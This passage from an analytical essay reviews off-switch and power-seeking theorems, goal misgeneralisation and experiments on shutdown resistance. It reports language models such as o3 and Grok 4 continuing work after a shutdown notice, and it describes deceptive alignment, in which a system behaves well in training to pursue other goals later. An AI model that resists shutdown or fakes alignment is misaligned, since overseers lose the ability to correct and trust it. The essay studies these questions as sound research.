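| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide, even if the human never makes mistakes, and the slightest chance of human error makes it prefer to act without waiting. This may be harmless if the certainty is justified, since the robot wants what the human wants. But the robot then defers only while it is uncertain, and it will become less uncertain as it keeps learning about the human.

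Programming the robot to be more uncertain than the evidence warrants can make it defer to a human when it would do better to act on its own. If the act is good 95 per cent of the time but the robot believes the figure is 60 per cent, it will wait for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time and achieve an average value of 0.85, instead of the 0.90 it would get by acting without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified, and that excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more acts to choose from.

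Later papers vary what the players know and how the human errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the earlier analysis represents an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. That is an odd way to represent a person, but it makes no difference to the robot in the example, because a human who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth exactly as much to it as one who has a 10 per cent chance of always choosing the worse option. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the robot different information. The robot can always defer to a rational human who knows everything relevant, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything itself. If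 only the robot can tell whether the act is worth +1 or −1, it can act in the first case and switch itself off in the second, which yields 0.6 without asking anyone.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers everything it could be wrong about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. His robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely goals the human has. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it count the −50 as +54.

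A faulty robot expects the risky act to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about the human's goal would change its choice. It therefore ignores an instruction to shut down, even though it is uncertain about her goal. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and the human has the second kind of goal. These cases lower the average by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is −1.05.

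If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can tell it to take the safe act and shut it down if it does anything else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if a faulty robot can find a way to avoid receiving the instruction. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, a working robot shuts itself down too and is useless. If the reward only makes up for what the robot would otherwise have gained, the smallest advantage, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, can determine what it does.

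Carey's robots are consistent with the theorem, which assumes the robot has the right beliefs about what the human wants. But they undermine the theorem as a reason to rely on uncertainty for safety. People want an off switch mainly to guard against mistakes they didn't foresee, and a mistake in the robot's model can remove the uncertainty that was supposed to make it defer.

### Help, trade and the power to retaliate

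Agents often gain from others' choices because other people know or can do things that they can't. This can be true even when the other person's aims partly differ from theirs. Suppose a patient has to choose among nine treatments whose values to her are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the nine is on average 1.485 better than a random pick. If her estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values, picking the treatment that looks best to her gains her an average of 1.485 × 0.3, or about 0.45, over a random pick. Her doctor's interests have a correlation of only 0.5 with hers, perhaps because he earns more from some treatments, but his estimates of what suits him have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth. If his errors are unrelated to her interests, letting him choose gains her an average of 1.485 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.59.

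Trade doesn't require shared aims. Schelling mentions an insurance firm that offers a client cash instead of repairing her car. Suppose the repair would cost the firm $1,000 but is worth only $700 to the client. If the firm offers $850, each gains $150. The firm doesn't have to know what she will do with the money, and because she can refuse, the deal goes ahead only if she prefers it.

Agents can gain from another party's power to hurt them. Myerson describes two players who meet twice. In the first round, each gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, but an aggressive player who meets a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing. If this were the only round, both would be aggressive. In the second round, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a player who is aggressive alone gets 40 and the other gets nothing. Each player then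 does best by matching the other, so they can agree to be friendly in the second round if both were friendly in the first, and aggressive otherwise. A player who cheats in the first round gains 20 but loses 30 in the second, so both stay friendly and each gets 80 in total. The agreement holds as long as they value a unit in the second round at more than two thirds of a unit in the first.

Now suppose that one player can visibly force the other to be friendly in the second round. She is then sure of 50 in that round. But neither player now expects to be punished for the first round, so both are aggressive in it and get 20. Her total falls from 80 to 70 because, by making the outcome depend less on the other player's choice, she can no longer make her own promises believable.

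### When another's choice is worth having

The off-switch example can be put in a more general form. Let X be how much better an act is for the agent than not acting, and let *v* be the probability that another party will veto it. If the agent would otherwise act, it gains by leaving the choice to the other party when

covariance of permission with X > *v* × (average of X).

The covariance is positive if the other party tends to permit the act when it is good for the agent and veto it when it is bad. The right-hand side is what the agent would lose if the vetoes came at random. With a human who errs 10 per cent of the time, the covariance is 0.384, the chance of a veto is 0.42, and the average of X is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084. The gain from waiting is 0.384 − 0.084 = 0.3, which is the difference between the 0.5 from waiting and the 0.2 from acting.

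The covariance is positive only if the other party has information the agent lacks and preferences that overlap with the agent's. If the agent already knows X, or the other party's preferences are unrelated to the agent's, the covariance is zero and a veto can only do harm. If the other party is an opponent, the covariance is negative. The agent can act only on its own estimate of these quantities, which is why Carey's faulty robots ignore a human who could have helped them.

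But the formula compares leaving the choice to someone else with acting blindly, and an agent may be able to ask for advice and still make the decision itself. In the example, a robot that hears the human's verdict before deciding would follow it if she errs less than 40 per cent of the time and ignore it otherwise, so it would never do worse than a robot that has to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, as a similar limitation, that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. If a test would reveal the act's value but lower the robot's payoff by *k*, the robot would prefer disabling the switch and running the test to waiting for the human whenever *k* is less than *e*.

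So if people have good information, an agent has a reason to listen to them, but not necessarily to let them overrule it. To accept being overruled, it needs a reason like the driver's, that others will respond to what it has given up. Suppose the human refuses to run any robot that could override her. A robot that insists on the final say gets 0, while one that gives it up gets 0.6 − *e*, where *e* is her error rate. The robot therefore does better to accept a switch it can't disable as long as she errs less than 60 per cent of the time, even though it would ignore her advice if she erred more than 40 per cent of the time.

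## Whether the theorems describe trained agents

In the models so far, an agent maximises a utility or reward function. Developers of AI systems mostly train a neural network until it behaves well, rather than writing down a goal and installing it, so any goals the network has are a by-product of the training. To apply the theorems to such a system, we have to assume that it acts as if it maximised expected utility, and that its goals resemble a random draw.

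### Does training remove incoherent preferences?

Omohundro argued that agents who don't maximize expected utility are open to exploitation, like the woman whose circular preferences keep her driving between three cities. The same argument applies to training, because developers keep the systems that succeed, and a system that wastes its resources succeeds less often. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* lists three ways coherent agents could become more common: an agent may reform its own preferences, its makers or a selection process may favor coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete the rest.

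Writers who make this argument often say that theorems support it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than it could have had. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't state that an agent who violates the axioms can be exploited.

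Thornley mainly criticizes the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a man can't choose between a Fabergé egg and his wedding album. If he were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer the egg. If he still can't choose, he has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and his preferences are incomplete.

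Although no utility function represents his preferences, such a man can avoid being exploited by never choosing anything he likes less than an option he has already turned down. Suppose he has the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album. If he then swapped the album for the egg alone, he would end up a dollar poorer. Under this policy he keeps the album, because he likes the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar he gave up. Thornley proves that if the man's strict preferences are transitive and he can foresee the trades on offer, the policy never requires him to act against his preferences.

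Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the most careful arguments from exploitation and defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. Thornley points out that its arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

One commenter replied to Thornley that such theorems do exist if we include completeness among their assumptions, and that people had already questioned whether an AI system must have complete preferences. The two largely agreed about the mathematics. The commenter also thought that nobody can argue for AI risk from these theorems without a separate reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals.

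We can work out how incomplete preferences affect the simplest prediction about options. Suppose an agent can take outcome 1 now, or move and then choose between outcomes 2 and 3. It has two concerns, such as money and sentiment, and prefers one outcome to another only if the first is better on both. Its rankings of the outcomes on the two concerns are random and independent.

| What the agent's preferences require | Probability |
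|---|---|
| moving, because outcome 2 or 3 beats outcome 1 on both concerns | 7/18, or 39% |
| staying, because outcome 1 is the best on both concerns | 1/9, or 11% |
| neither | 1/2 |

With complete preferences, the agent moves with probability 2/3. When its preferences are incomplete, as here, it still leans towards the later choice, but in half of all cases they don't determine what it does, and we would need to know how it chooses in those cases.

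Thorstad cites Bales (2025) for a more general doubt about whether expected utility is a good model of artificial agents. Training will make an agent coherent only if coherence is worth the effort. A flaw in an agent's preferences does harm only if somebody finds it and can exploit it. Most fraud relies on false information, which works just as well against an agent with coherent preferences, so effort spent on detecting lies might protect the agent better than effort spent on coherence. Company boards also face strong competition, yet they vote by majority, which can lead a board to prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Training probably removes the kinds of incoherence that often cause failure during training and leaves many of the others.

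### Utilities over whole histories

Even if a trained agent did maximise expected utility, this alone would tell us nothing about what it will do. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agrees with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had objected that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the exact history that the agent brings about and 0 to every other. AI Impacts also accepts this point. A robot that twitches at random then maximises utility as well as one that builds a bridge. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, but that he stood by the post's overall argument.

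Whether a claim about "most utility functions" is true depends on what the functions assign utilities to. Suppose a robot can go to a building site or to an empty yard. At the site, it lays one or two bricks at each of ten steps, so it finishes with 10 to 20 bricks. In the yard, it can only raise its left or right arm at each step, and it finishes with no bricks.

| What the robot cares about | Possibilities at the site | Possibilities in the yard | Probability of going to the site |
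|---|---|---|---|
| the number of bricks at the end | 11 | 1 | 92% |
| the whole history of its moves | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

Both rows assume that every possibility is equally likely to be the robot's favorite. At the site, the robot has far more influence over the world, but this gives it no reason to go there if its utilities range over whole histories.

One reply is that we should give more weight to simple goals. "As many bricks as possible" is short to describe, while a preference for one arbitrary sequence of a million left and right movements takes about a million bits to specify. This is a good reason to set aside the robot that twitches at random. But some simple goals are about actions, such as always raising the left arm or never telling a lie, and an agent with such a goal may have no use for more bricks.

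A better reply is that people train systems to get results. A developer who rewards a robot for finished walls does not reward it for raising its arms in a particular order. This supports counting by outcomes, at least for systems that plan towards results. But it is a claim about training, which neither expected utility theory nor a count of utility functions can establish.

### Retargetable decisions

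Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left extending them to learned policies for future work. Turner and Tadepalli took a step toward this by showing that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, or even to prefer outcomes with higher utility.

The theorem applies to any procedure that takes some setting, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some rearrangement of the setting always turns a choice of A into a choice of B. Suppose there are *n* such rearrangements, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting. Each setting that leads to A is then matched with *n* different settings that lead to B. So among all the settings that can be produced by rearranging a given one, those that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least *n* to 1.

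In their Pac-Man example, with its six ways of assigning utilities to death and the two fruits, four procedures give the following results:

| How the player selects an ending | Assignments in which survival is likelier than death |
|---|---|
| takes the best | 4 of 6 |
| takes the worst | 4 of 6 |
| picks one at random | 6 of 6 |
| always takes death | 0 of 6 |

Only the first three are retargetable from death to the fruit. A player that always takes the *worst* ending usually survives, because death is the worst of the three endings in only two of the six assignments.

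The theorem covers a great many systems, but it assumes very little about why they act as they do. The player that picks at random survives two times in three only because it survives in two of the three endings, and it won't resist if someone takes the cherry away. Turner and Tadepalli call a policy power-seeking if it leads to states from which an agent could achieve many goals. A policy can do that even if the agent doesn't value or defend those states.

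The theorem's prediction also depends on what the setting rearranges. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The player starts with five possible moves. Suppose all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If the procedure attaches rewards to the moves themselves and picks the best, four rearrangements in five favor a fatal move, so the theorem predicts death. If it attaches rewards to what is on the screen much later, the theorem predicts survival, because the player can reach far more screens alive than dead and most rearrangements therefore favor climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful to anyone who wants to give a system new tasks.

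Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to training. Suppose a designer can reward a player for holding a key in the first room or a sword three rooms away, and the player can finish with only one of them. If the key earns more, a good learning algorithm produces a player that stays in the first room, and swapping the two rewards produces one that leaves. (In their version, the player can also finish with both, so a good enough algorithm should always produce a player that leaves.) DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for playing video games, never finds its way out of the first room, so no change of reward can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable, and therefore that the tendency to seek power grows as algorithms improve.

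That is plausible, since a training method that works for only one task is not very useful. But the theorem counts all the rearrangements of a designer's rewards, and designers choose rewards that produce behaviour they like, rather than choosing at random, and check the results. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't show that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world.

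### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes into account that training rules out many goals. It defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. It assumes that the agent has learned one of these, and that each is equally likely.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit this training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though all its feedback in training was correct.

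Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down, which leads to a state it visits only once, or it can do something else. Training never tested the rewards of these new states, so rearranging those rewards among the states always gives another goal that fits the training.

Suppose shutting down is optimal for one of these goals, and the agent could instead go to some other state and keep returning to it. The agent would receive the shutdown reward only once but the other state's reward many times, so the shutdown reward must be higher. If we swap the two rewards, the agent does better to avoid shutdown. If the agent can reach *n* such states, there are *n* different swaps, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, or 90 per cent if *n* is nine.

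A state counts only if the agent's discounted number of visits to it is more than one, so the number of states that count depends on the agent's patience. If the agent can stay in a state for good, then with a discount rate of 0.5 that state counts only if the agent can reach it on the next step. With a rate of 0.9, the agent must be able to reach it within 22 steps, and with 0.99, within 459.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that no reward is negative, and this makes a large difference to their result. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 3 once if it shuts down, or 2 at every step if it stays active, and its discount rate is 0.9. Staying active is worth 20, so the agent avoids shutdown. Subtracting 4 from every reward makes shutdown worth −1 and staying active worth −20, so the agent shuts down at once, although it ranks the individual states exactly as before. The result therefore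 depends partly on whether the agent's rewards make being active better or worse than receiving no more reward.

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is harder to defend. In CoinRun, the compatible goals include every way of assigning rewards to places the agent never saw in training. If the agent had picked one of these goals at random, it should have headed for an arbitrary place in the new level. Its goal was wrong, but it still ran to the end of the level, as it had in training. Even the example that motivates the theorem therefore suggests that learned goals extend familiar patterns to new situations, and we can't count permutations to predict how often that leads an agent to avoid shutdown. More generally, Tarsney says results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's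 sense.

### Which values could the agent easily have had?

Thorstad thinks that permutations are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. The permutations would be relevant only if we also assumed that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged sets of values.

Thorstad doesn't believe that he could easily have valued robbing an old lady above helping her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, only a quarter of the possible rearrangements of his preferences would put helping her first, and with 99 crimes on the list, only one in a hundred would. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal. Thorstad thinks an intelligent agent with reasonably good training could similarly learn that shutting down is better than harming people, however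 many harmful things it might do instead.

The best reply drops the assumption that goals are random. Training selects for behaviour, so it rewards two goals equally if they lead to the same behaviour wherever the trainers look. A boy who helps old ladies when his parents are watching may care about old ladies or about his parents' approval, and praising him strengthens whichever motive he has. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies this to capable AI systems. If a system has broad goals that conflict with ours and knows that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. The rewards for behaving well will reinforce the goals that led it to do so. It would seek power more openly once it noticed it was no longer in training.

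Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralise to some degree. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. But he thinks such mistakes become rarer as training covers more situations, and that no known example comes close to a goal of disempowering humanity. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

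That answer is good evidence against the old worry that a machine would take its instructions literally because it didn't understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about the system's goals, since a system that had learned only to give answers its trainers approve of would say the same thing. How systems act when they have the chance is better evidence. The reply explains why good behaviour in training can't rule out a bad goal, but Thorstad is right that the possibility of hidden goals doesn't tell us how common they are.

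### When an agent learns to value the means

The agent that collected keys had learned to pursue them even though they were useful only for opening chests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a common training method can lead to this kind of mistake. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, but people choose things for what they lead to as well as for their own sake. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them but an assistant infers that she likes them, it will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

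Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes the rewards that a person expects to follow. A learned reward function conflates the two, in their terms, if it mixes some of the value into the reward. They show with a small example that even a little mixing can be disastrous. An agent waits in a common state, passes through a preparatory state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with reward *M*, and goes back to waiting. It can also stay in the preparatory state, where it receives −1 at every step.

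Suppose *M* is 20 and the wait lasts 15 steps on average. A full round then takes 17 steps and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. If the learned function gives a weight of more than about 13 per cent to value and the rest to reward, the agent's best policy under that function is to stay in the preparatory state forever. That policy earns −1 per step under the true function, which is the least any policy could earn. If *M* is 1,000 and the average wait is 1,000 steps, a weight on value of just over 0.2 per cent has the same effect.

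The usual method of learning rewards shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they choose the clip with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that this method learns the value function instead of the reward function if each clip is a single step, people also consider where the step leads, and the comparisons connect all the states. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

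Something similar happened in a 2018 study that Marklund and colleagues describe. Researchers trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned function gave a high reward for being near the top. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The researchers could see this and correct it, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some merely useful state is easy to stay in.

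They also describe a new reason for an agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down and approve of each step it takes towards doing so. If the learned function rewards the steps themselves, the agent may keep repeating them and never finish, because shutting down would end the rewards. It would stay active to keep preparing for shutdown, whereas in the older argument an agent stays active because it can't pursue its goals otherwise.

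An agent of this kind would not fit the theorems about random goals, but it could still behave in the way people feared those theorems implied. A traveller who is sure she will get to Brighton doesn't mind if the railway closes the other stations. An agent that had learned to value having many destinations would mind, and might pay to keep the stations open even if it never took a train. It might also make poor use of what it kept, like the player at the top of the ladder. The harm would depend on what it had learned to hold on to. A rung of a ladder is no use to anyone else, but people might need to take back a password or control of a bank account.

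## Experiments with simulated agents, people and language models

Experiments are needed to establish whether any real agent keeps options it doesn't need or tries to stop others from changing the outcome. This behavior is easiest to study in simulated agents, whose goals the experimenter sets, and hardest to study in language models, because nobody knows what goals they have, if any.

### Two agents on a grid

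*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) describes the last of a series of experiments on whether agents with unrelated goals hinder each other. A slow agent, representing a human, shares a grid with a fast agent, representing a powerful AI system. At each step, both move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Each agent has its own random reward for every pair of positions the two can occupy, so the slow agent may get a high reward in the top row only while the fast agent is in a corner.

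The slow agent first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the fast agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze these policies, and the fast agent learns the best response to each. For every pair of positions, the researchers calculate each agent's formal power, averaged over the goals the two might have. They measure agreement on final goals by the correlation between the agents' rewards, and agreement on instrumental goals by the correlation between their formal power. The second correlation is negative if positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

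The first grid was three cells by three. When the agents had identical rewards, their formal power was identical too. The slow agent did slightly better with the fast agent in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the fast agent made better use of the central position for both. When their rewards were unrelated, the correlation between their formal power was about −0.5. It rose to zero only when Harris and Suo raised the correlation between the rewards to about 0.2, though that figure depends on how they mixed identical and unrelated goals.

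The figure is negative even though an agent with unrelated goals has no wish to do harm. A simple case, in which both agents care only about the next step, shows why. The fast agent knows what the slow one will do, so it picks the best of its own moves. Counting staying put, it has three moves in a corner and five in the centre, so its formal power is 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 in the centre. The slow agent doesn't know what the fast one will do, so it can only pick the move that is best on average. The more moves the fast agent has, the closer together the averages for the slow agent's moves are, and the less the slow agent gains by choosing. When the slow agent is in the centre, its formal power is about 0.69 if the fast agent is in a corner and 0.65 if the fast agent is in the centre too. Over the whole grid, this effect alone produces a correlation of about −0.6.

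So the slow agent does worse because its choice has less effect on the outcome, and it would do just as badly if the fast agent moved at random. This supports the earlier point that an agent can gain from reducing another's influence even if the other isn't an opponent. But the result depends on assuming that each agent cares where the other is. The rose breeder and the composer care about different things, so they would have had nothing to compete for.

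Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and 961 pairs of positions. They also tried a version in which the agents couldn't occupy the same cell. The goals were unrelated throughout, and the table gives the correlation between the agents' formal power:

| Agents | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| short-sighted (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| far-sighted (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

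The conflict therefore also appeared on the larger grid, but the rule that agents can't share a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lose moves when they are next to each other, so they are worse off in the same positions and their interests agree a little more. A far-sighted fast agent can use the rule to shut the slow agent in a dead-end corridor, and its formal power was highest in the positions from which it could do this. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount rate above 0.9.

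Of these experiments, the corridor best illustrates the second claim, because the fast agent benefits from being able to take options away from another agent whose goals are merely different. But formal power measures how good a position is on average over many goals, and Harris and Suo don't report how often the fast agent went to the corridor or blocked it. The result therefore shows that the ability to block is valuable, but not how many agents would use it. The slow agent also never adapts to the fast one, so its figure measures how well the behavior it had already learned works in a changed environment, whereas Turner and colleagues' original measure is the best an agent could do. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on examples and not on a systematic study, and they noticed in early tests that the results depended quite strongly on how the fast agent behaved while the slow one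 was learning.

### Helping an agent by widening its choices

If most goals are easier to achieve with more options, one agent should be able to help another without knowing the other's goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, tested this by training helpers that were rewarded only for how much choice another agent, the leader, had. One of their measures of choice counts the states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. Another, which they call immediate choice, is highest when the leader is equally likely to make any of its possible next moves.

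In the first test, the leader's goal was to reach an apple behind a door that only the helper could open, by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there without being told about the apple. In a second test, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Helpers that looked far ahead kept out of the way, but some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a leader inside a dead end has few places to go.

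Franzmeyer and colleagues then used immediate choice in two harder games. In one, the leader could pick up an apple only while its partner stood on another side of it. With a partner that moved at random, the leader's immediate choice was 19 per cent of the maximum and it earned 4 per cent of the possible reward. With a cooperative partner, its immediate choice was 55 per cent and its reward 94 per cent. A helper trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In the other game, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were trained to increase its immediate choice than when they were trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's immediate choice changes at every step, while its reward changes only when a pursuer catches it.

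These results are good evidence that options are useful to an agent whose goal the observer doesn't know. They can't show that agents seek options, because the researchers rewarded the helpers for providing them. The measure also gives the maximum score for immediate choice to a leader that has no idea where to go. A leader with five possible moves that makes one of them 90 per cent of the time, and the others equally often, scores only 29 per cent of the maximum, even if its favorite move leads straight to an apple. The helper at the entrance to the dead end made the same kind of error when it protected choices that the leader had to give up to get what it wanted.

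### People at the slot machines

Liljeholm's group at the University of California, Irvine, studied whether people prefer to have control over what happens. The group reports in *The Role of Outcome Divergence in Goal-Directed Choice* that participants preferred a pair of actions with distinct outcomes to a pair with similar ones.

In the fuller version of the experiment, 24 students played four imaginary slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Two of the machines gave one colour 70 per cent of the time and a second colour otherwise. The other two gave a third colour 70 per cent of the time and the second colour otherwise. Before each round of six plays, the player chose a room with two machines and could use only those two. Her choice of machine affected which colour she was likely to get only if the room had one machine of each kind. When all the machines paid the same on average,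 players chose rooms with both kinds significantly more often than chance.

To check whether players just liked seeing more colours, the group ran a second experiment with 24 other students, in which a computer would play one of the two rooms for them, using that room's machines in turn. Players preferred a mixed room to a uniform one if they would be playing in it themselves, but not if the computer would. They also cared more about playing for themselves when the machines differed from one another.

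The group suggests that people may want control for its own sake. But the players also had a practical reason to want it. Every few rounds, the experimenters changed what the tokens were worth, always after the player had chosen a room. Some of these changes made one kind of machine worth $2.30 a play and the other $1.60. A player in a mixed room could then switch to the better machine, while a player in a uniform room was stuck with one kind. If each kind was equally likely to be the better one, the uniform room was worth $1.95 a play on average. The mixed room was therefore worth an extra 35 cents a play after such a change, for the same reason that waiting was worth something to the planner with the plot of land.

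The group's evidence that players gave up money for control has a similar problem. When a uniform room was worth $2.30 a play and a mixed room $1.95, players showed no significant preference between them. The $1.95 is the average of the mixed room's two machines. A player who used only the better machine would get $2.30 there too, so she gave up no money by choosing the mixed room. When the uniform room was worth $1.60, the mixed room was worth 70 cents more to anyone who used its better machine, and players strongly preferred it.

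Sensible planning and a liking for control would therefore lead to much the same choices in these experiments. The experimenters could separate the two by fixing the tokens' values permanently and telling the players, which would make flexibility useless. The group acknowledges that the preference might then weaken or disappear. Real payments would also help, since the money was imaginary. The finding is relevant only to the first claim, because no other person's choice affected what the players got.

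### Language models that face a shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown to keep working. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) summarises the fullest version of this work, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

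The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance was 2 per cent for o3, 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the instructions added that the models should comply even if it interfered with their task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that complying took priority over any other instruction.

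Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar experiment for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and read the model's reasoning to find out why it resisted. Their model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to collect problems until there were none left and then submit all its answers, so a shutdown halfway would prevent it from finishing. They counted it as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately after the notice. They ran each version 1,000 times:

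| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| the instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| they warn that one may come and say to allow it | 84% |
| they say that it takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| the same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model resisted because two of its instructions conflicted and it was unclear which mattered more. Some of the failures weren't resistance, because the model had mistakenly stopped requesting problems as a way to accept the shutdown, which only another request would trigger.

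Gemini therefore failed to comply at once in 93 per cent of the original runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the resistance rates from Schlatter and colleagues, because the strict definition counts a model that investigates before complying as a failure. One of Gemini's most common responses was to try to submit its answers early, which would finish the job without preventing the shutdown.

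Even with a perfect score in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, even in their own version of the test. They treat the matter as a risk of accidents, in which a model does harm that neither it nor the user intended.

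In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that the concern had always been that a model would work out that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. Nobody, he said, had expected models to value survival for its own sake, and an explicit instruction that outweighs the model's reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning is absent. The reply distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model's given task, from a general form, in which training has made the model tend to preserve itself whenever it can. The experiment was consistent with the narrow form alone, so it gave no extra support to the general one. The reader answered that he had been worried about the narrow form all along, since a model that thinks harder will find that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

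Palisade's researchers say they never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. So the two teams disagree mainly about how much it matters that the right wording stops the behaviour, and less about its cause. Another reader doubted that the warned version was really ambiguous, since a person taking a maths quiz who had been told to let go of their pen if anyone came to take it wouldn't hide the pen.

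I think the reader who objected is right about what the theory predicts. An agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to avoid shutdown only until it finishes, and the models always complied with shutdown after finishing. This is evidence against the models having survival as a final goal, but they could still have had it as an instrumental one. However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda are also right that a model that misread its instructions would have produced the same results.

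Thorstad gives four reasons why the Palisade results don't show that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would be catastrophic. The task involved no harm, it was only one task, most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions stopped it. The first two reasons are strong. The third is true of the versions that told the models to comply, but without that instruction three models resisted nearly every time. The fourth depends on people foreseeing the conflict and writing the right instruction, and here that took two attempts.

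### Later tests and everyday use

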